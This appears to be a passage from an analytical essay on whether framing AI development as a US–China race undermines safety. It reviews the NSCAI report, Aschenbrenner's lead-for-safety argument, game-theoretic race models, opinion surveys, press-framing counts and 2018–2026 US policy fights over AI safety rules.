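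The commissioners took safety more seriously than the final report's language about winning might suggest. They thought that growing dependence on AI in battle could pressure states to field untested systems quickly and encourage designs that react so fast that people have little time to oversee them. This was very close to the critics' claim about corner-cutting, but the commissioners blamed military competition and the spread of the technology rather than the way people talked about it.

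The commissioners saw the danger mainly abroad. They noted that Russia had used poorly performing robotic ground vehicles in combat in Syria, and that neither Russia nor China had published rules for autonomous weapons like the Pentagon's. Those rules require senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon that can kill before development begins and again before deployment. The commissioners judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that its AI weapons were safe and reliable. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the RAND study Scharre cited, which found the Pentagon's testing methods far from adequate for AI. The commissioners did recommend improving those methods in another chapter.

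They also wanted to talk to rivals. Besides the promise on nuclear weapons, NSCAI proposed these steps:

- adding AI to existing security talks with Russia and starting similar talks with China, which had resisted American proposals for nearly a decade but had recently shown some interest;
- agreeing with allies on standards for developing, testing and using AI weapons;
- researching ways to verify future arms control agreements without revealing military secrets;
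- designing weapons that unauthorized people can't use or reprogram, and possibly sharing those designs with Russia and China.

The last idea resembles the nuclear locks that Kania had recommended as a model. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) also called for a regular US-China dialogue on science and technology. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commissioners didn't think competing required the United States to end joint AI research or cut off all technology trade.

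The critics could therefore support much of the final report. They would object that urgency affects every part of a program, including the tests. The manager of the V-22 Osprey had blamed a funding deadline for skipped tests, and a commission that tells the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025 is also setting a deadline. Officials can reduce this risk by funding tests as urgently as weapons and by letting a failed test delay a program, but recommending speed in one chapter and caution in another can't remove it.

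The commission did influence the institutions it targeted. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress had already put several of the commission's recommendations into the defense law for fiscal year 2021. Race talk may not have been necessary for this, because the commissioners also gave Congress detailed proposals, and later draft laws, that members could adopt with little work.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

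Some people accept that racing is dangerous and still want the United States to be well ahead. If a developer's closest rival is far behind, it can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. The NSCAI commissioners made a related argument, that the United States had to lead international work on AI safety because of its expertise, military strength and published policies.

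Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to bring decisive military power to whoever had it first. He wanted the United States and its allies to have a comfortable lead so that they could give up part of it at the critical moment and use the time to make their systems safe. He feared that if their lead was only a few months, they would have to continue without that pause.

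The argument is stronger than a simple call to win, because the purpose of the lead is to make caution possible. It also addresses a weakness in some of the critics' proposals, which work only if every serious competitor slows down. A developer with a two-year lead can pause for six months even if its competitors keep going.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, objected that racing for a lead creates the dangers the lead is supposed to prevent. They said the United States might lose the race, since at most one country can win it, and that the race might cause a war. They also said people might lose control of AI altogether, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it.

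They argued that countries competing to reach AGI first risk a "race to the bottom" in safety precautions and regulation. Their example was the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. A government that removes safety rules to gain a year's lead has to use part of that year to make up for the missing rules, or the lead does not improve safety.

The danger of war comes from how the country that is behind sees its rival's lead. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defense possible. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat such systems. But as Rendall and colleagues pointed out, fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear is unjustified. Beijing may see a comfortable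 American lead as an emergency, and may think it has less time to act as that lead grows.

A lead is also hard to measure, because tests of AI are imprecise, and it may not last, because spies could steal the leader's work. American developers who believe they are 12 months ahead might plan to spend six of those months on safety, then discover halfway through the pause that Chinese agents have copied their latest system and they have no lead left. Horowitz doubted in 2018 that any country would get far enough ahead in AGI to make its advantage permanent before others caught up. If he was right, Aschenbrenner was wrong about both the danger of coming second and how much time a leader would have.

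Rendall and colleagues argued that trying to gain a lead can reduce safety more than having the lead improves it. This doesn't show that a lead is useless once a country has one. The size of that reduction depends partly on what China is doing. They wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States could be more careful at little risk, and an American rush might persuade China to start racing. If China is already racing in secret, Aschenbrenner's case is much stronger.

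Another argument for going faster doesn't depend on using a lead to slow down later. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. An essay in it by the political scientist Sarah Kreps is subtitled "how accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability". If the uncertain period is the main danger, shortening it might be safer. But using a lead to slow down before AGI would lengthen that period, so the two arguments for moving quickly lead to opposite conclusions about what to do as AGI gets close.

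### What the two sides disagreed about

Much of the disagreement over the term "arms race" was about its definition. Horowitz predicted many AI arms races, and Scharre later denied that there were any. Yet they agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology, that companies do most of the development, that governments can't easily judge their rivals' progress, and that this uncertainty may lead them to rush. Unlike Horowitz, Scharre would use the term only if military spending rose abnormally.

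The disagreement over who was ahead was also partly about what "ahead" meant. Ding tried to measure a country's overall potential in AI, while Allison was mainly interested in how widely China used it. China could be behind the United States on Ding's index and still have far more people paying with their phones.

People did disagree about China's intentions, although here too they were sometimes discussing different things. Allison thought AI was essential to the Party's survival, and Rendall and colleagues saw little sign of a Chinese rush to superintelligence. They can both be right, because a government can badly want facial recognition and have no plan to build a machine smarter than any person. The hard question is whether Chinese leaders would use a military advantage in AI if they had one, and whether they would give up the chance of one if the United States did the same. Speeches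 can't settle either point. Allen, for example, had met Chinese officials who feared an arms race while their country was exporting armed drones.

The two sides also differed on whether China would show restraint if the United States did. The NSCAI commissioners expected Russia and China to break a ban on autonomous weapons, but thought a promise about nuclear launch was worth seeking even with no way to check it. It therefore matters which limits a rival would want to keep for its own sake. Someone can expect China to cheat on limits to drone software but still keep AI away from its nuclear weapons.

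They disagreed most directly about what race talk does. Horowitz and the commissioners hoped it would push Congress and the Pentagon to act, while Scharre feared it would encourage other countries to take shortcuts. Both views assume that such talk changes what governments do. A speech about beating China that moves officials in Washington will probably also affect officials in Beijing, who were already translating American reports on AI. Hass and Balin had observed in January 2019 that public statements and national plans on both sides were reinforcing a zero-sum view of the competition.

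## Models, surveys and news counts that tested the claims, 2019 to 2022

Neither Horowitz nor Scharre had measured the effects of calling AI development a race. From 2019, other researchers studied parts of the dispute more systematically. Several built mathematical models of developers racing each other, two political scientists ran an experiment on American public opinion, and a group at CSET counted how often the press described AI as a competition.

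### How long the race lasts

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, so teams can't learn from each other. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, proposed studying the race with evolutionary game theory, which describes how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) then worked out the evolutionary model in full.

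Their race has a fixed number of rounds. Teams play safe or unsafe in each round. Playing safe costs a little, while playing unsafe costs nothing and makes the team faster. Teams share a small income from their products each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe team may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. It also earns nothing for the round if inspectors catch it.

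The table applies the paper's formulas to races of two lengths. The prize is 10,000, teams share an income of 4 each round, and safety costs 1 per round. Unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but face a 60% chance of disaster over the whole race and a 10% chance of getting caught in any round.

| Team's choice | Rival's choice | Average payoff per round, 100 rounds | Average payoff per round, 1 million rounds |
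|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 61 | 0.87 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 31 | 0.80 |

In the short race, a team does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe teams earn much less than two safe ones. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, unlike the situation NSCAI called one. In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing to a team's average earnings per round, and a team does better by playing safe whatever its rival does.

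Han and colleagues also included a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Such strategies often sustain cooperation in repeated games, but they fail in a short race because a team that is safe even once falls behind and can't catch up. A government that promises to be careful as long as its rival is careful has the same problem if a brief head start decides the contest.

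In the model, if unsafe teams move *s* times as fast as safe ones in a short race, regulation also helps when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Above the lower threshold, all teams are better off if they all play safe, but safe play spreads without regulation only above the higher one.

| Speed of unsafe teams | All gain from unsafe play | Regulation helps | Safe play spreads anyway |
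|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Risk below 9% | 9–70% | Above 70% |
| 1.5 times | Below 33% | 33–78% | Above 78% |
| 2 times | Below 50% | 50–83% | Above 83% |
| 3 times | Below 67% | 67–89% | Above 89% |

With more than two teams, regulation helps over a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe team can beat all the careful ones.

In Han and colleagues' model, regulation can do harm when the race is long. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% and inspectors catch unsafe teams half the time. Two unsafe teams would each earn about 1.35 per round, while two safe teams would each earn 1. Safe behavior can still spread, because a safe team takes all the income in any round when inspectors catch an unsafe rival. The researchers concluded that governments should sometimes monitor less and encourage risk-taking.

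That advice doesn't account for harm to people who don't build AI, because the paper's measure of "social welfare" is the developers' average payoff. In one extension, a disaster also hurts rival teams, but still no one outside the race. A regulator who had to protect those people would set the limits lower. The formulas also leave out the risk of disaster for a conditional team that copies an unsafe rival, which probably makes that strategy look too good in long races.

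Competition alone is enough to make carelessness spread when a big prize seems close, so the short race supports the 2018 critics. The long race complicates their case because competition doesn't have this effect there. A developer who thinks AGI is 50 years away has little reason to skip tests to reach it first.

Han and colleagues wrote that rhetoric about the race, and about how close it is to AGI, might strongly influence the outcome, but they left this for future work. One possible mechanism is that the rhetoric makes the end of the race seem nearer, so developers in a long race behave as if they were in a short one. It could then reduce safety without making anyone more hostile.

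The model's payoffs also allow for a self-fulfilling race. If the chance of disaster in the short race is 70% instead of 60%, a team should play safe only if it is about 80% sure that its rival will too, so even modest distrust is enough to start a race. This reasoning extends the paper's model, in which teams copy what succeeds and don't weigh their rivals' intentions.

### Why companies might cooperate

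All these numbers are assumptions, since Han and colleagues had no data on how real developers trade safety for speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, looked at why companies would make that trade in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

Most companies have three reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and governments regulate. Askell and colleagues thought all three were weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex system, and the people it harms may not be customers. The researchers compared the risk to non-customers with a possible brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018 and endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' owners.

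Competition rewards speed, which weakens these incentives further. Companies have a collective action problem if each would prefer a more careful industry but fears losing out by being careful alone. Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to payoffs in Han's short race.

| Factor | Companies are likelier to cooperate when | In Han's short race |
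|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the others to be careful | Not included |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all are careful | Each earns 51 |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if others are careless | It falls from 51 to 0.8 |
| Low advantage | A careless company gains little if others are careful | It rises from 51 to 61 |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if all are careless | Each falls from 51 to 31 |

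The biggest obstacle in this example is exposure, which is what a careful company loses if its rival cheats. It would lose almost everything, whereas a company that cheats a careful rival gains only 10. Protecting careful companies from that loss, for example with a rule that bars unsafe products from the market, would help more than a small fine for cheating.

Race framing probably makes some of these factors worse. A manager who reads that rivals will do anything to win has less reason to trust them and may overestimate what winning is worth. But talk about the dangers of a race could make the shared downside clearer and cooperation more attractive. The paper's four recommendations were to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborate on research and engineering problems, allow more outside oversight, and reward companies that meet ethical and safety standards.

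Askell and colleagues also addressed the argument that AI development has no finish line. Companies competing endlessly to stay ahead still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gap between them is small, so the lack of a finish line offers little reassurance about safety.

Askell and colleagues were less sure that being first is worth much. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. Some studies have found that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to cut corners. They therefore presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast.

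They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. This is the same idea as the critics' claim about rivalry between states, and they didn't test it either. Their solutions would be harder to apply between countries, because the United States and China have no common court or regulator that could punish a careless developer.

### A hostile country close behind

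*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a November 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states competing to deploy a risky technology first. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may reach the next level over time. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A deployment can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states, but a state at the top level can deploy safely.

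The winner's payoff is 0, and a disaster gives each state a payoff of -1. The loser's payoff is minus its enmity, which is a number between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the United Kingdom would probably not take big risks to build a weapon before the United States does, but Russia might.

Suppose a state expects to lose to a rival unless it deploys now. The best version it can deploy has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing to the rival. The state's enmity, *e*, is how bad it considers a rival's win, on a scale where a disaster is 1. The expected harm is *e* from waiting and 0.1 + 0.7*e* from deploying, so deploying is better if enmity is above one-third.

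Such a state may become more careful if it catches up, because it then knows how to build the same weapon more safely. In one of the paper's examples, a lagging state that deploys its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Once it reaches the leader's level, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance of disaster.

| Enmity | State that is behind | Shared risk if it catches up |
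|---|---|---|
| Very low | Waits until the technology is safe | Stays at zero |
| Moderate, or high but with weak technology | Waits | Rises |
| High, with technology that might win | Deploys early | Falls |

The last row complicates the common view, which the critics often shared, that the closest races are the most dangerous. A moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival can be more dangerous than a tie, while a huge lead is fairly safe because the other side gives up. This is also a problem for people who want the United States to stay ahead, because a policy that slows China without putting winning out of its reach could increase the risk.

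Stafford and colleagues cautioned against trying to manage the gap based on these results. They thought it might be better to reduce enmity. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it. This finding is the draft's clearest support for the critics, provided that race talk increases enmity.

Safer technology can also lead to more disasters in the model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use a weaker and safer version. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then consider the most powerful version safe enough to deploy.

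The critics usually treated safety work as a straightforward good. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a reason to be careful about partial safety improvements, particularly when armies are holding back a weapon because they don't trust it. But in a very hostile race, where states would deploy the weapon anyway, the same improvements reduce the danger.

These results assume that each state knows exactly how advanced the other is, whereas Horowitz and Scharre thought governments could rarely tell. They also assume that a disaster is always worse than losing. Someone like Rovere, who thought the country with slightly worse AI would lose every battle, might not accept that. When the model allows several outcomes, the draft reports the safest one, so real governments might do worse.

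Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied what happens when states know less about each other. They found that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead makes victory much more likely. They added that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into power and too little into safety, though one that learns it is far behind may give up. Exaggerating China's progress or the value of a small lead could therefore add to the danger if those who make safety decisions believe the exaggeration.

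### What Americans thought about an arms race

By 2018, many Americans did seem to underestimate their country's lead. In June of that year, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, political scientists at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. They reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and later co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The survey asked some respondents to rate American AI research against that of other industrialized countries and others to rate China's.

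In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's report, about 46% of respondents rated American AI research above average or the best in the world, while 52% said the same of China's. In 2017, however, Americans presented 34% of the papers at a major AI conference, compared with 23% for researchers in China. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that news stories about China catching up might explain the mistake. But Americans also underrate their country's science in general. In an earlier survey, only 15% of the public called it the best in the world, compared with 45% of scientists.

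The main experiment was about an arms race. Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. Some went straight to the questions. The others first read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior National Security Council official.
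- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, through steps such as joint research and common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

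On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Many saw no conflict between the two policies. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and 29% of those who supported cooperation also wanted more military investment.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The nationalist article didn't noticeably increase support for military AI, and the Hawking article had little effect, although its warning about war was almost the same as Musk's. Musk's name or the exact wording may explain the difference. It could also be chance, because only one of the six comparisons (three articles, two policies) produced a clear result.

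The experiment can't rule out that race talk makes people more hawkish, because every respondent, including those who received no article, had read that an arms race was beginning. To measure the effect of that framing, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a group that read about Chinese and American AI with no mention of a race. The nationalist article may have added little because respondents had already read about an arms race in the introduction.

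A warning about the dangers of an "arms race" made people less eager for military AI. The critics would have hoped for that effect, but many of them wanted people to stop using the phrase. The phrase may therefore do less harm when a speaker uses it to urge restraint, as the researchers who signed the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons did.

Respondents were not especially pessimistic about working with China. Their average estimates of the chance of cooperation ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48% for making sure that AI shares human values.

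More recent polling also suggests that fear of China doesn't decide most voters' views on AI regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States lost its lead as a result. Respondents had to choose explicitly between the two, a choice politicians rarely offer them.

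Both surveys were of the general public, not of the people who decide how long a laboratory tests its systems.

### How often the press used race framing

CSET's *Mainframes*, published in August 2020, was the first systematic count. Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as a competition. They classified each description by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate people to change something, or criticize the framing.

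Articles most often used the framing to explain, but the share that used it to motivate or criticize grew. Both uses were more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion pieces, than in Reuters, a news agency. The Americans who most often used the framing to motivate people came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments did so most often. CSET searched only English-language articles, so it didn't measure how often Chinese officials used such language at home.

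The distinction is useful because the critics were mostly worried about motivation. A senator who says that America must win is asking people to hurry, but a reporter who writes that two countries are competing may not be. A researcher who counts both as race framing could overstate how much of it puts pressure on developers. The count also includes criticism of the framing, including articles by people who wanted others to stop using the phrase.

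In May 2021, the same group released a much larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021). They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three other ways of describing AI.

| Description of AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
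|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| A source of great wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| A threat to jobs | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was by far the most common of the four, but more than 95% of articles about AI used none of them, and many of those articles were ordinary business news. The number of uses grew mainly because the press wrote much more about AI. Competition appeared in about 1.4% of AI articles before 2020 and 1.3% in 2020.

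These figures include many articles that had nothing to do with China. The search matched words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "competition" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and included contests between companies as well as countries. Google was the organization mentioned most often in the competition articles. Press release services accounted for about 30% of the uses, with 380 from PR Newswire alone, so some of the "race framing" was probably companies advertising their products.

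The search also missed relevant articles. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the articles in which it had found none of the four descriptions, and six should have counted. If that rate of 2.4% holds for the rest, the search missed almost 3,000 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only six articles. The database also lacked the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, so it left out "The New Arms Race in AI", one of the best-known examples of the language the critics objected to.

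### A peak before China's plan

In both CSET studies, the share of AI articles that described a competition peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan. The plan therefore can't have introduced the press to this way of writing about AI, but it may have given journalists a new competitor to write about.

The campaign against autonomous weapons probably contributed to the early peak. Articles that quoted the 2015 open letter on an AI arms race would match the search, and Imbrie and colleagues linked that year's peak in articles about killer robots to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Opponents of an arms race may therefore have helped spread the phrase.

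The early peak doesn't show that talk of a race with China was declining when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper. The studies didn't count articles about China separately, and a fall in articles about competing companies could hide a rise in articles about competing countries. The share of articles that describe a race can also fall while their number rises, if coverage of AI grows fast enough. If 20 of 1,000 articles about AI describe a race in one year and 130 of 10,000 do in a later one, the share falls from 2% to 1.3%, but the number grows more than sixfold.

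*Mainframes* covered specialist publications, where descriptions of AI became more varied after 2015. In the larger study, publications for general readers converged on describing it as a competition. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that harder language among foreign policy specialists between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to the wider public, and that this could undermine cooperation on testing and safety. The timing fits, but both groups of journalists could have been responding to the same events, such as the Pentagon's interest in AI from 2014.

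Counts are also a poor measure of influence. A deputy secretary of defense who talks about a "Sputnik moment" in one budget meeting may affect more programs than hundreds of press releases. The critics' case depends on race framing reaching the people who control budgets, research or tests, which could happen even if the framing appeared in only one article in a hundred.

### What governments wrote

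Official strategies are closer to the decisions that worried the critics. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The Dangerous Image of the 'AI Arms Race'"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarized a 2025 study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The documents they cited date from 2017 to 2021, so they mostly cover the years of the original debate.

Schmid and colleagues compared the papers with what one would expect in an arms race:

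| | In an arms race | In the strategy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | One side's gain is the other's loss | Sometimes zero-sum, sometimes shared |
| Participants | Unified states | Networks of ministries, companies and universities |
| Motives | Security | Security, economic growth and status |
| AI | A weapon | A key technology whose meaning governments leave open |

They proposed the term "geopolitical innovation race" for this mixture of competition and cooperation. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a note from their research group in Darmstadt, added that governments seldom used opportunities for cross-border cooperation. The study supports Roff and Scharre's argument from definition and, unlike Scharre's spending test, covers what China said it was doing. But governments write strategies for publication, and their secret military plans could look much more like an arms race.

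The new term, "innovation race", would not obviously make anyone safer, since a company can cut corners to win that kind of race too. Schmid and colleagues found that American documents praised risk-taking and learning from quick failure, while Chinese ones promoted rapid, top-down development. Both attitudes could encourage haste without any mention of weapons. They could also be harmless. For example, a researcher who fails quickly in a laboratory may find a problem before anyone uses the product.

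Schmid and colleagues recommended avoiding the arms race metaphor because it could lead to escalation and favor speed over safety and ethics. For the point about speed, they cited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper, which had raised it as a possibility. After seven more years of research, they had better evidence about what governments wrote, but no case in which the metaphor had made a developer less careful.

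None of the other models, surveys or article counts directly tested whether race framing changes a developer's safety work either. A direct test might randomly assign engineers to read about a race or about ordinary research progress, then ask them to decide whether a system is ready for release. Another would compare a laboratory's testing plans before and after its managers started to talk about beating China, with a similar laboratory whose managers didn't as a control.

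## Whether race talk weakened safety rules

Nobody has published the results of such a test, so the best evidence is what companies and officials said when they opposed or removed safety rules. Between 2018 and 2026, many of them cited China as a reason.

The critics' first prediction, that race talk would lead to corner-cutting, applies to both governments and developers, and either can cut corners without the other. A government might repeal a reporting rule while laboratories keep testing as before, or a laboratory might halve its testing while the law stays the same.

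### Who used the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces who promoted the story of an AI race with China from 2017 to 2025, and why. Liu's summary in *Transformer* draws on newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and companies' submissions to the government. Technology companies used the story to argue for military contracts, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls.

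OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centers faster, have the government buy more AI, and relax copyright limits on training data. The company would presumably have wanted all of these even without a Chinese competitor. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

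This method can show what people asked for and which arguments they used, but not what they would have asked for if China had been far behind. Researchers who look for examples of the China argument will also tend to miss cases where a company fought a rule without mentioning China.

Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the center where Liu was a resident journalist, and Hashim, one of the paper's authors, edits Transformer. These ties might make the authors more sympathetic to AI regulation. But the article also criticizes people close to the foundation. Liu listed CSET and RAND, which the foundation funded, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race. The foundation also once gave OpenAI $30 million and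 has close links with the AI company Anthropic.

### Testimony and lobbying, 2018 to 2024

In April 2018, two months after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented their paper, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate. The hearing followed news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

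China was one of several arguments raised in a hearing about privacy, and the senators were not considering any AI safety rule that references to China could have helped defeat.

By 2023 the Senate was discussing AI safety rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identified "AI nationalism" as one of the ideas that shaped them. One speaker wanted to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, agreed that something had to be done but used China as an example of how not to regulate.

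The China argument became more prominent in 2024, in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already argued, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance.

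The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Opponents had cited China as one of several reasons to reject the bill. In his veto message, Newsom instead objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He may still have listened to people who worried about China, but the public record doesn't show it.

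### The repeal of Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden signed the broadest federal order on AI safety up to that time. It required developers of powerful general-purpose models to share safety test results with the government. It also led to guidance on the government's own high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about benefits. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

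Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform. Their reasons, as quoted by Defense One, were that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also set a policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI, which is competitive language but doesn't name a competitor.

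David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, later defended the repeal by pointing to China. On the day of the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that alarmed many Americans. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Republicans had promised the repeal six months before R1 came out, so Sacks was adding a justification after the fact.

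Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with Gupta's. Gupta warned senators that China regulated AI too heavily, while Sacks suggested that China might not regulate AI the way Biden had. Opponents of regulation could use either argument, which is a reason to doubt that they were always motivated by beliefs about China.

### "Winning the Race" and the state laws

The White House's July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", gave the competition as its main reason. According to Transformer, the plan opened by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposed removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up the government's own AI purchases. Sacks said winning meant that the world would run on American technology instead of China's.

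However, the plan also recommended some safety work, including government evaluations of advanced models for national security risks and research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

That spring, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws had used the same argument, warning that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The House passed the moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, kept advertising against what its chief executive called a "patchwork" of state laws. In December, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order intended to limit such laws. It begins with the benefits of American leadership and describes Biden's order as an attempt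 to "paralyze this industry".

The Senate vote is evidence against Samm Sacks's remark. Supporters of the moratorium had invoked China, but almost every senator voted against it.

### The order Trump postponed

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, because it feared that criminals would use it to attack critical infrastructure. The White House responded by drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release, so that experts could find and fix weaknesses.

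Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. People gave several explanations.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The order could get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else | Trump, to reporters | Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) |
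| Trump "just hates regulation" | An unnamed source | Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) |
| Voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow down releases and become mandatory under a later president | David Sacks, in a call to Trump | Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* |
| Several chief executives couldn't attend | Unnamed sources | Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) |

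The president cited China as his reason for the postponement, but it was probably one of several. Sacks's objections are hard to separate from the concern about China, since he believed regulation would make the United States fall behind. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies were developing advanced AI, also spoke to Trump before the postponement. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the order even though they also competed with Chinese developers, so fear of China alone can't explain why the companies disagreed.

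The race argument probably mattered more to the president than to Republican voters. Kahn reported a poll in which 79% of these voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, but Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also asked for mandatory testing that week.

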